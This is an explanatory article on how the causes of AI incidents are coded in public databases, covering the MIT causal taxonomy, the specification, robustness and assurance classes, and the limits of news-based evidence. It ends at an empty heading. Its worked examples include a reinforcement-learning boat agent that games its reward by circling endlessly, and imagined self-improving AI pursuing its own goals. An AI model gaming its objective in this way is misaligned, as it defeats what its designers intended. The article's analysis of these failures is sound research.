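# How the causes of AI incidents are classified: failure mechanisms, lifecycle stages and the reliability of coding

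## What does it mean to code the cause of an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system appears to have contributed to harm or a near miss. Public databases now hold thousands of incidents, which researchers sort by type of harm, industry, who was harmed and, in some schemes, cause. Coding an incident's cause means choosing, from a list of categories, the label that best describes how the harm came about, based on the available documents. These are mostly news articles, and relying on them causes much of the difficulty in coding.

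On 9 November 2026, for example, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. It was the first day of a passenger trial. Six passengers, an operator and a safety officer were aboard, and nobody was injured. Editors of the AI Incident Database filed the event as Incident 1825, based on a notice in which the city suspended the service and gave the cause as unknown, pending an investigation.

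The harm is easier to identify than the cause. There was a collision with no injuries and at most some damage to the bus and the wall. The software may have misjudged the distance to the wall, or it may have measured the distance correctly and accepted too narrow a gap, and the notice gives no reason to prefer either explanation. It is also unclear from the notice when the fault was introduced. The crash happened in operation, but engineers may have set the safety margin months before, testers may never have tried a narrow street with a wide vehicle coming the other way, or whoever planned the trial may have picked an unsuitable road. Those responsible could include Autonomous a2z, which built the bus, and the city whose trial it was, but the city assigned no blame.

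There are four questions here: what harm occurred, what mechanism caused it, at which stage the failure arose, and who was responsible. The answer to one does not determine the others. If investigators find that the road was too narrow for the bus, responsibility may move from the builder to the planner, but the harm stays the same.

### The working vocabulary

Each of those questions is a facet, which coders answer for every incident in a collection. The failure mechanism is how a system, or its use, produced the harmful outcome. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse without being its only cause; the large vehicle in Toyooka is a plausible example. The stage of introduction is the phase of the system's life in which the fault entered, whether design, data collection, training, testing, deployment or operation. Coders must distinguish it from the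 stage at which the harm occurred.

An incident report is a single document about an incident, and one incident may have many. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced the AI Incident Database, gives the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner as an example. They were a single incident with 18 reports at the time, and there was open disagreement about how far technology or human factors were to blame. A coder who labels that incident has to decide how to handle conflicting reports.

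Coders follow a codebook, which contains written definitions, examples and decision rules. In one set of definitions in the AI Incident Database, coders may enter "Accident" only if the system certainly or very probably did something unexpected and the harm followed from that, and "Unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. Its codebook, written for the language models that did most of the coding, goes further by requiring a verbatim passage from the source material to support every label. If no passage supports a value, the coder must enter "unknown" rather than rely on general knowledge. In one case, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon is coded as the organisation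 that used the system, but the provider is coded as "unknown" because the article does not name the robot's maker.

Codebooks also differ in how many labels they permit. Allmendinger and colleagues allow only one risk type per incident, the primary one, but as many types of harm as the material shows. Single-label coding counts each incident once, so the category totals add up to the number of incidents, but the coder has to rank causes that may have been jointly necessary. In the warehouse incident, the coder would have to choose between the robot's movement and the decision to keep a pressurised irritant within its reach. Multi-label coding allows both, but two coders can then disagree about how many causes to list as well as which ones.

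Coders also have to choose how far back to trace the cause. The proximate cause is the event or fault closest to the harm, and the underlying cause is whatever explains why that fault was there. In another incident from the same collection, Stanford researchers ran recorded interviews through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers against 0.19 for white speakers. They traced the gap to the systems' acoustic models, the components that turn sound into units of speech, rather than to differences in wording, because the gap was just as wide when speakers from both groups said identical phrases. This cause is unusually well supported, but it is still a proximate one. The acoustic models might have done worse on Black speakers because of the training recordings, tests that averaged over all speakers,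 or somebody's decision about what was worth testing.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, draw the distinction in terms from biology. Phenotypical categories cover what an observer can see of an incident, and genotypical categories cover the underlying factors. The paper warns that classification schemes rely too heavily on phenotypical categories, and that identifying the underlying factors may require system inputs and outputs, training and testing data, or the model's weights. A chain of causes also has no natural end, so a codebook has to specify how far back coders should trace it. Otherwise, two careful coders can agree on everything in an article and still record different causes.

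### Where the records come from

Three public collections supply most of the material. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes reports from anyone and has human editors review them. It held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), and by mid-November its incident numbers had reached 1828. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its curators also select cases by hand from public sources, and it had over 850 entries in 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 across the AIID and AIAAIC,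 as the two collections stood in September 2026. The third collection, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, uses software to gather its entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026.

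That last figure is not comparable with the others because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The category is broad enough to include an entry from 1 December 2026 about a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI might collapse the value of land and gold. When Allmendinger and colleagues kept only events in which harm had occurred and merged duplicates, the OECD monitor contributed 6,129 incidents that the two curated collections lacked.

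None of the three makes the cause a required entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists causes as a partial, optional field in the AIID and finds no explicit field for failure mechanisms in the other two. Another OECD entry from 1 December, for example, concerns parole records that South Korea's Ministry of Justice had published with personal details masked. People undid the masking with AI tools or by copying and pasting, and the data of 507 individuals was exposed for over a year. The entry's labels give the industry, the people affected, the type of harm (human or fundamental rights) and the AI system's task ("Other"), but they don't record that the masking was defective, which another ministry would surely want to know first.

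### Harm schemes and cause schemes

The South Korean entry has a harm scheme, a set of categories for what happened and to whom, whereas a cause scheme has categories for how it happened. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts both kinds and leaves each scheme to its contributors. Its *List of taxonomies* describes the scheme of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as classifying harms for the public policy community. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) details the technological and process factors that produced an incident.

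The two schemes differ in scope. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that GMF classifies technical failures, while the AIID also includes incidents in which nothing technical failed. For example, a deepfake that deceives voters comes from a system that worked as intended. McGregor has said that this breadth was deliberate and that the founders rejected the names "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" because those words exclude intended harm. A harm scheme can label every incident in such a collection, but a scheme for technical causes fits only some of them and requires more detailed evidence. In 2024, when the AIID held over 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, less than a third of the collection in each case.

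One reason to code causes is that failures with the same mechanism can lead to very different harms. In one of McGregor's examples, a woman in China was publicly shamed for jaywalking because a recognition system had detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer building a self-driving car needs to test whether its software also mistakes pictures of people for real people. The engineer would not find this case by searching for crashes, but would find it by searching for a cause code.

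The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the Toyooka bus misread a distance, its makers should improve its perception. If the street was too narrow, the city should change the route, and improving the bus's perception would waste money. McGregor describes a social network whose translation feature turned "good morning" into "attack them", and police then arrested the man who had posted it. In 2021 no technical fix could rule out such errors, but a company that understood this could still clearly label the text as machine translation.

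The remaining use is to follow trends, which calls for caution. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models sort AIID reports along five taxonomies for this purpose. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix three things: how readily people report incidents, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Editors' working habits also affect the counts. Some of the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026 came from going back through older reporting (Atherton, 2026). An event also reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and passes the record on. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks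 down residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. If slow-acting causes go unrecorded more often than causes that end in a crash, the shares of different causes will be skewed along with the totals.

### What the reports leave out

All these uses depend on the label being right, but public reports seldom contain enough detail for a coder to check it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes existing databases as holding mostly high-level information, which is enough to identify broad classes and trends, and says that identifying causal factors depends on fuller incident data. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Tesla accidents. In one AIID entry, a car braked without warning on a highway, and in another, the Autopilot system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. These failures have different mechanisms and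 need different repairs. But reports of such accidents often lack the technical detail to tell them apart, so investigators and journalists end up treating a dozen crashes as one group.

Paeth and colleagues separate two reasons for the gap. The first is that some facts exist but are unavailable to outsiders. The developer or the organisation that used the system holds the model's configuration, the logs and the test results, and rarely volunteers them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Compulsory reporting could do much to make such facts available.

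Other facts are unattainable because nobody has them any more or ever did. A company may not have logged the inputs that led to the failure, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Customers may have altered a system in ways its developer never saw. Systems also change over time. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident among the points at which things can go wrong. Once a developer has retrained a model without keeping the old version, nobody can examine the system that failed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory regime would have to operate with missing information.

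To call an AI system the cause of a harm is to claim that the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently. This claim is counterfactual, so no document can record it directly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. To determine which families officials would have accused anyway, one would need to know how they would have chosen cases without the algorithm, and it is not even clear when the problematic components came into use. The algorithm may have been decisive for some families and only a contributing factor for others, but the database holds a single incident for all of them.

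Scheme designers have mostly responded by letting coders record doubt. The CSET codebook in the AI Incident Database has a field for whether the technology's behaviour can be linked to the harm, and coders may answer "Maybe". GMF coders mark a cause as known or only potential. Such labels can change as evidence comes in. Toyooka has promised to publish the cause of its bus accident once investigators determine it. Until then, the defensible entry for the mechanism is "unknown", even if a misjudged gap seems the obvious explanation.

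## What does the MIT causal taxonomy record, and how much does it tell us?

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is broad enough for a coder to classify the Toyooka accident now, before investigators have found out what went wrong. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) defines the taxonomy's three facets, each with three values, as follows.

| Facet | Value | Definition |
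|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk arises from interaction between humans and AI, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
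| | Other | The description leaves the intent unclear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or at no clearly specified time |

Deployment begins when end users, and no longer only developers, are using the product.

In July 2026 the Brazilian actress Fernanda Montenegro denounced online advertisements that used her AI-generated image and voice to promote a fake medicine for the elderly, according to an entry in the OECD's monitor. The natural code for this incident is human, intentional and post-deployment, because fraudsters made the decisions, they expected to deceive people, and the harm came from using a generative tool.

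The Toyooka bus crash is coded as AI for entity because the bus steered itself into the wall, unintentional for intent because nobody expected that result, and post-deployment for timing because six passengers were aboard. If the bus had hit the same wall a week earlier with only its engineers inside, the timing would be pre-deployment, although the fault would have been the same. If investigators conclude that the street was too narrow, the entity changes from AI to human but the timing stays post-deployment, even though somebody chose the street before the trial began.

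### From eight pathways to three facets

The scheme derives from a matrix in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015; workshop version 2016), which sorts the ways an AI system might become dangerous. The matrix combines four kinds of cause with two stages to give eight pathways, lettered a to h. Most of the examples concern imagined future systems.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
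|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) A saboteur alters the software during development | (b) A hacker reverses a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises it |
| By mistake | (c) Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | (d) The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | (e) A complete program arrives from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | (f) A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
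| Independently | (g) A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals | (h) A self-improving system goes wrong after reaching superhuman ability |

Slattery and colleagues started from this matrix in a "best-fit framework synthesis", a method for reviewing a literature quickly. Reviewers pick an existing framework and sort their material into it. They then look for themes in whatever does not fit, revise the framework and sort again, until the categories stop changing. The team sorted risk descriptions taken from published documents, a collection that has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They chose the matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and highly cited, and had adequate definitions.

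To make the taxonomy usable, the MIT researchers first split its causes into two variables, "cause" (inside or outside the AI system) and "intent". Three authors tested this and found "cause" too broad to apply, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of what causes a risk. They replaced it with "actor". In the next round, two coders reduced every facet to three values. One of the four experts and potential users consulted then objected that "actor" blurs the line between agents and tools, since a gun is not an actor in a shooting, and "actor" became "entity". The causal taxonomy therefore has no variable called "cause", and none of its facets covers the failure mechanism.

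Coders also classified each risk as its source presented it and tried not to infer anything further. That is sensible for a literature review, where the description is all there is to classify. But a coder who applies the same rule to an incident is classifying a journalist's account of the cause, which may be wrong.

### Risks and incidents side by side

The repository's coders could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. Automated classifiers have since applied the three facets to incidents, and the AI Incident Database displays one set of these labels, covering 988 incidents.

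| Facet | Value | Published risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

The newest labels come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, where about half of all incidents are labelled intentional and 2% pre-deployment. The intentional share is higher than among the 988 labels, which could be because the tracker uses a different classifier or because it covers more recent incidents.

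Fraud has certainly raised the share of incidents coded as intentional. The trends page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that share rising every year from 2021 to 2025, along with the share attributed to humans. In an earlier snapshot of the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, likewise found that impersonation for profit was the most common theme among 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026. About half of recorded incidents are now intentional, but many of these are ordinary fraud by people using working AI tools, not the deliberately malevolent AI that Yampolskiy had argued was the most important problem in AI safety.

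The near-disappearance of "Other" is somewhat suspicious. Some of the drop is expected, because a published risk may be vague or span both phases, while an incident happened at a particular time. But a careful coder with only news reports would probably find the entity ambiguous in more than 8 of 988 cases. The classifier seems to have coded whatever each report implied.

The database has 416 intentional incidents but only 281 with a human entity and 8 with "Other", so at least 127 incidents must combine "AI" with "intentional". It is more likely that the classifier assigned the intent to a fraudster and the entity to the fraudster's software than that so many systems had harmful aims of their own. The definitions allow this, since they include generating harmful content as an example of a risk caused by AI. On that reading, the Montenegro advertisements could just as well be coded as AI,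 intentional, post-deployment.

### How many bits each facet carries

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how well a facet separates incidents. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of incidents with each value and the sum is over all values. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

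A facet with a 98/2 split carries about 0.14 bits of information out of a possible 1 (0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644). Someone who labelled every incident "post-deployment" without reading any reports would match the tracker's label about 98 times in 100. The pre-deployment label appears on only one incident in fifty, but it is informative when it does (5.644 bits), and those incidents may be worth pulling out and reading.

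The exact counts for the 988 incidents allow the same calculation with all three values of each facet, for a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Timing carries 0.22 bits, entity 0.93 and intent 1.07. Timing carries 1.31 bits over the published risks, so it did separate the material the team designed it for, although a quarter of those risks are in "Other". On incidents, the three facets together carry at most 2.2 bits, so the scheme's 27 possible codes distinguish incidents less well than five equally common categories would.

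These figures are upper limits on how much information the labels can provide. Coders who tossed a coin to label each incident would produce a full bit of entropy but no information about the incidents. A low figure is more conclusive, because if nearly all incidents truly have the same value on a facet, even perfectly accurate coding of that facet would provide little information.

### When a risk occurs and when a fault enters

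Some of the imbalance in timing is unavoidable, because a system usually has to be in use before it can harm anybody. The rest arises because Yampolskiy's two stages referred to when a system becomes dangerous, while the MIT facet refers to when the risk occurs.

The speech recognition systems that made more errors for Black speakers fall into different categories under the two schemes. Their acoustic models had the weakness before any customer used them, so they belong under mistakes before deployment in the older matrix. The MIT code is post-deployment because customers encountered the errors after release. The same applies to almost any fault that developers build in and fail to notice.

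The guidance for coders is inconsistent about whether timing means when a fault entered or when the risk occurs. Its example of a pre-deployment risk, a vulnerability that results from coding errors, is classified by when the fault entered. MIT's June 2026 update also describes timing as the lifecycle stage from which the harm stems. Judging by the published risks, coders seem to have mostly gone by when the risk occurs. The repository defines "unequal performance across groups" as the result of design decisions and biased training data, both of which come before deployment, yet 53% of the risks under that heading are coded post-deployment and only 18% pre-deployment.

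Yampolskiy had similar trouble, and acknowledged that dangerous properties can enter at both stages and that most problems fit several categories. His paper lists design mistakes that nobody detected before release under mistakes after deployment. It also puts one of its few real cases, IBM's Watson swearing, under pathway h, although it attributes the swearing to learning from bad data.

The 2% figure is therefore not evidence that only 2% of incidents originate in design, data or training. The true share could be many times higher without changing the labels. Slattery and colleagues call the timing categories a simplification, because developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. Other researchers use finer lifecycle stages to try to address this.

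### Are the categories too broad to guide prevention?

The main complaint against the scheme is that it groups together incidents that have nothing useful in common. The code "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" covers the Toyooka bus, the Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, the translation feature that turned "good morning" into "attack them", and the speech recognition systems. No single repair would prevent any two of these. The facet totals imply that at least 241 of the 988 incidents share this code, and it would not help an engineer decide which of them to read.

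This weakness comes partly from the original matrix. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) pointed out that the matrix covers neither the technology involved nor the likelihood and severity of harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that broad causal categories are too loosely specified to be useful alone, and they built a second taxonomy, of seven risk domains, to use with this one. Combining the two helps somewhat, but the subdomain closest to a technical failure, "lack of capability or robustness", holds 253 of the 988 incidents and would include both the bus and the Tesla. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) instead derives its categories from real privacy and ethics incidents, with prevention as an explicit aim.

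A few broad facets are useful because coders can apply them widely. Almost all of the 988 incidents have a definite value on every facet, while far fewer have labels for technical causes. The same facets also fit a risk framework, a news story or an entry in another database, so researchers can compare sources that otherwise share no categories. In MIT's pilot study, the causal taxonomy was the easiest of five for language models to apply.

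Coders will agree on a facet if nearly every incident has the same value, so ease of application is a weaker argument for the taxonomy than it seems, at least for timing. Slattery and colleagues worry that frameworks' focus on post-deployment risks may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. Comparing their 13% with the 2% for incidents cannot show whether this worry is justified, because coders usually label a fault from development as post-deployment once it has hurt someone.

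The argument is much stronger for intent. A rising share of intentional incidents is worth knowing about, despite the usual doubts about reporting, because making a voice generator more accurate does not protect the people fraudsters deceive with it. Slattery and colleagues propose something similar for entity, with training requirements to address human decisions and technical standards to address the actions of AI systems. That is riskier because, as the 127 incidents above suggest, the entity label may only reflect which part of the story the classifier picked out.

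Even intent is an imperfect guide to which incidents involve technical faults. In the risk database, 75% of the risks under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" are coded as intentional, because attacks are deliberate. Anyone who excluded intentional incidents when looking for faults would miss the cases in which an attacker exploited a weakness that developers could have fixed.

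## Do specification, robustness and assurance cover the technical ways AI fails?

The MIT facets put the Toyooka bus and the Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light under the same code. Another scheme divides such incidents by what went wrong technically, though it began as a way to sort research problems. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, opened a blog with a post on specification, robustness and assurance as three areas of technical AI safety. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the blog to other researchers.

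*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) turns the three areas into types of accident. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

Robustness failures include distribution shift, in which the data a system receives in use differ systematically from its training data. Arnold and Toner imagine a skin cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. Corrupted data can also cause robustness failures, as can inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead the system. Assurance covers more varied problems. Nobody can test a modern model exhaustively or easily explain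 its decisions, a badly designed interface may hide faults, and the system may act faster than a person can react. Operators may also stop checking a system that has usually been right.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Specification is the hardest of the three to identify, because the word can refer to what people want a system to do, what they build it to do or what it does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes these meanings with the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

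- The ideal specification is what the designer really wants: the mug arrives in reasonable time, and neither it nor anything else breaks.
- The design specification is what the designer actually builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place.
- The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use.

In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Alexander (2018) credits the DeepMind blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed" and points out that other software can show the same discrepancy.

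A wrong objective is a gap between the ideal and the design. If the design is sound but the robot drops the mug because glare blinds its camera, the gap is between the design and the behaviour, and this is a robustness failure. Someone who sees only the broken mug can tell that the robot didn't do what its designer wanted, but not which gap was responsible. To determine that, they would need the design specification, which companies rarely publish.

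Specification gaming is narrower than a wrong objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Amazon's experimental résumé-screening tool had a wrong objective but did not obviously game it, because it reproduced the pattern in its training examples instead of finding a loophole. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired, so the tool rated similar candidates highly and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as misspecification, because resembling past employees is not the same as being a strong candidate.

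### From research agenda to incident code

The AI Incident Database published its first complete taxonomy in July 2021. CSET defined the taxonomy and applied it to every incident then in the database, with a changing group of Georgetown students filling in the entries (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). Arnold and Toner based their paper on this taxonomy.

Using the three categories to code a whole database changed their purpose. CSET's introduction for policymakers had left out problems such as fitting AI systems into existing networks and training their operators. Arnold and Toner also left out deliberate misuse. Researchers can omit topics they don't plan to study from a research agenda, but people coding a database have to enter something for every incident.

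The taxonomy has a field called "Causative factors within AI system". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these definitions and counts:

| Code | Definition for coders | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or similar party | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
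| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | No definition | 22 |

Several of the taxonomy's other fields add up to 100 incidents, so coders marked the technical cause as unknown in about 22% of cases. The four counts add up to 118, which means some incidents have more than one code. If coders never gave an incident both "unknown" and a class, at least nine incidents must have two or three classes.

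The share of unknown technical causes, 22%, is surprisingly low. In the same collection, coders answered "unclear" for 44 incidents when asked whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred. They were apparently more willing to name a technical cause than to say whether anybody had been harmed, although news reports usually contain much better evidence about harm than about technical causes.

The wording of the specification code may explain part of this. Arnold and Toner's definition concerns the system's objective, while the coders' concerns only its behaviour. Hardly any designer intends a malfunction, so almost every accident fits the coders' version, including the robot blinded by glare. The 45 incidents are therefore weak evidence that wrong objectives were the most common technical cause. The sample was also unusual, as McGregor warned that it came mostly from the English-speaking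 world and that staff at the technology companies and other organisations then partnered with the database had contributed much of the original data.

### The codes on real incidents

Coders had unusually good evidence for classifying the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* as a specification failure, because the developer, OpenAI, published both the reward and the result. OpenAI was training an agent to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In an example of specification gaming, the agent earned the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finishing the race. OpenAI's suggested remedies, a little human feedback on the agent's behaviour or a "common sense" reward learned from many similar games, also address the objective.

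The Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light is a good example of a robustness failure. Recognising traffic lights was the right task, but the system did it badly on an input its makers had probably not tested. Training it on more images of the moon might help, but changing its objective would not.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives an example of an assurance failure from the American road safety regulator's investigation into crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems. In many of the crashes, the system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact, so drivers who were nominally supervising the car had no time to intervene.

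The AI Incident Database's *Incident 34* fits two classes. A six-year-old girl in Texas asked her family's Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, for a dollhouse, and it ordered one along with four pounds of cookies. When a San Diego newsreader repeated the command on air, some viewers' devices reportedly tried to order dollhouses too. Robustness is a natural code for the broadcast, because the devices should have ignored a voice from a television.

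However, Fortune (2017) attributed the accidental orders to Amazon's decision to turn on voice purchasing by default on a device that could not tell one speaker from another. On this account, the Echo worked as designed when it accepted orders from any voice, and the fault was in the specification. Amazon later used acoustic fingerprints to stop its own advertisements from waking the device, a robustness repair that does not stop a child from placing an order. The girl's family set up a four-digit purchase code, which would stop orders triggered by either advertisements or children. Coders for GMF, the taxonomy of technical causes, list "Underspecification" only as a potential cause.

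### When a wrong objective looks like poor robustness

Arnold and Toner use two imaginary blackouts at the same electricity company to show why the distinction matters. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The company's software interprets the data as massive oversupply and shuts down several power plants, which is a robustness failure. The second happens more than a year later, after the company has installed a new version with a filter for bad data. Prices soar in a heat wave, and the software varies the plants' output so rapidly to exploit them that dozens of turbines break. This is a specification failure because the algorithm took no account of wear on the equipment, and a data filter could not have prevented it.

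In the second blackout, the software's objective had been wrong from the start, but milder weather had hidden the problem. A journalist would probably write that the software failed in unprecedented heat, and a coder with that article would have good reason to choose robustness. One test is whether the software would still have done the damage if it had assessed the situation perfectly. In the second blackout it would have, because its objective left out wear, but in the first, accurate supply data would have kept it from shutting down the plants. To apply this test to a real blackout, a coder would need to know what the software was optimising.

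Rudner and Toner worry most about wrong objectives that become apparent only over long periods or when a system is used at large scale. These are also the ones coders are most likely to mistake for robustness failures, since they are noticed when conditions change.

Even Arnold and Toner's own examples are open to argument. In one of their robustness scenarios, based partly on the Chinese jaywalking case, driverless taxis brake for a singer's face on a bus advertisement. The designers wanted to protect pedestrians but programmed the taxis to brake for faces. The taxis correctly followed this proxy objective, so the failure could also be classed as one of specification.

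### Assurance failures usually come with another failure

A failure of assurance, such as being unable to monitor a system, usually causes an incident only if something else fails first. A system that never does anything wrong harms no one, even if it is impossible to monitor. In all three of Arnold and Toner's assurance scenarios, poor oversight allows an earlier fault to cause harm. The faults are a ship's vision system missing floating debris, a program sending ambulances to the wrong hospitals, and faulty wiring misleading an autopilot.

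Hoffmann describes a case in Arkansas, where an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A coder who may choose only one class can record either the miscalculation or the reason it went undetected, but not both.

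It is also unclear how bad oversight has to be to count as an assurance failure. The coders' definition requires that people could not monitor or control the system, but often they could have and did not. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test in place of applicants for British visas. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas because of these results. The reviewers had the authority to overrule the software, so on a strict reading this was not an assurance failure, but Arnold and Toner's discussion of operators who trust a system too much suggests that it was.

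A codebook could remove much of this overlap by treating assurance as a separate facet. Coders would first choose the fault that started the incident and then record whether anyone had a realistic chance to notice and stop it.

That would still leave ordinary errors without a suitable category. The Arkansas home-care algorithm contained mistakes, but diabetes is not an unexpected input for such software, and there is no sign that the state gave it the wrong goal. A voice checker that flags 97% of recordings is also failing under normal conditions. The coders' broad definition of specification would cover both cases, but it would then include wrong objectives, programming errors and plain inaccuracy, which need different fixes.

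### What coders use in 2025 and 2026

CSET has since switched from its first taxonomy to a harm scheme. The AI Incident Database's current list of applied taxonomies includes the harm scheme, GMF and MIT's taxonomy, but not CSET's first one. Codes from that first taxonomy still appear on the pages of early incidents such as the boat race.

Hoffmann's paper, also from CSET, sorts the causes of harm into six "harm mechanisms". Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, the largest group by a wide margin.

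The new scheme's "AI failure" category covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, so it does not distinguish a wrong objective from poor robustness. Attacks, which Arnold and Toner counted under robustness, have their own category, and much of assurance now falls under human oversight. The scheme therefore gives less information about technical faults and more about people and settings. That is reasonable for coders who work from news reports, but it would be little help to an engineer looking for incidents with a misspecified objective.

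Some cases that might once have been classified as specification failures are now classified as integration harms. Rudner and Toner treat social media recommendations of extremist content as misspecification because they presume the companies wanted engagement without radicalising anyone. Hoffmann treats Amazon's promotion of books with vaccine misinformation as integration harm because the algorithms were working normally, promoting popular and relevant products. The mechanism is much the same in both cases, and the choice of category depends on what the coder thinks the company wanted.

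Other recent schemes divide causes differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* records whether an adversary triggered an event. Of its 487 records, 92 are safety failures that no adversary triggered, and these can include both wrong objectives and poor robustness. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) has its own category for the cause of failure, designed for sectors such as telecommunications and energy.

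The OECD's monitor also uses the word "robustness", but to name a principle that an event bears on rather than a cause. It labels *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) "Robustness & digital security". The manufacturer blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from elsewhere. If that is right, the vacuum's AI may not have malfunctioned.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy as schemes for classifying causes, but does not list specification, robustness and assurance among them. It leaves open whether any set of categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every incident while staying specific enough to be informative. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms to contribute to one incident and does not insist on exclusive categories.

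## How can a technical cause be inferred from a news report?

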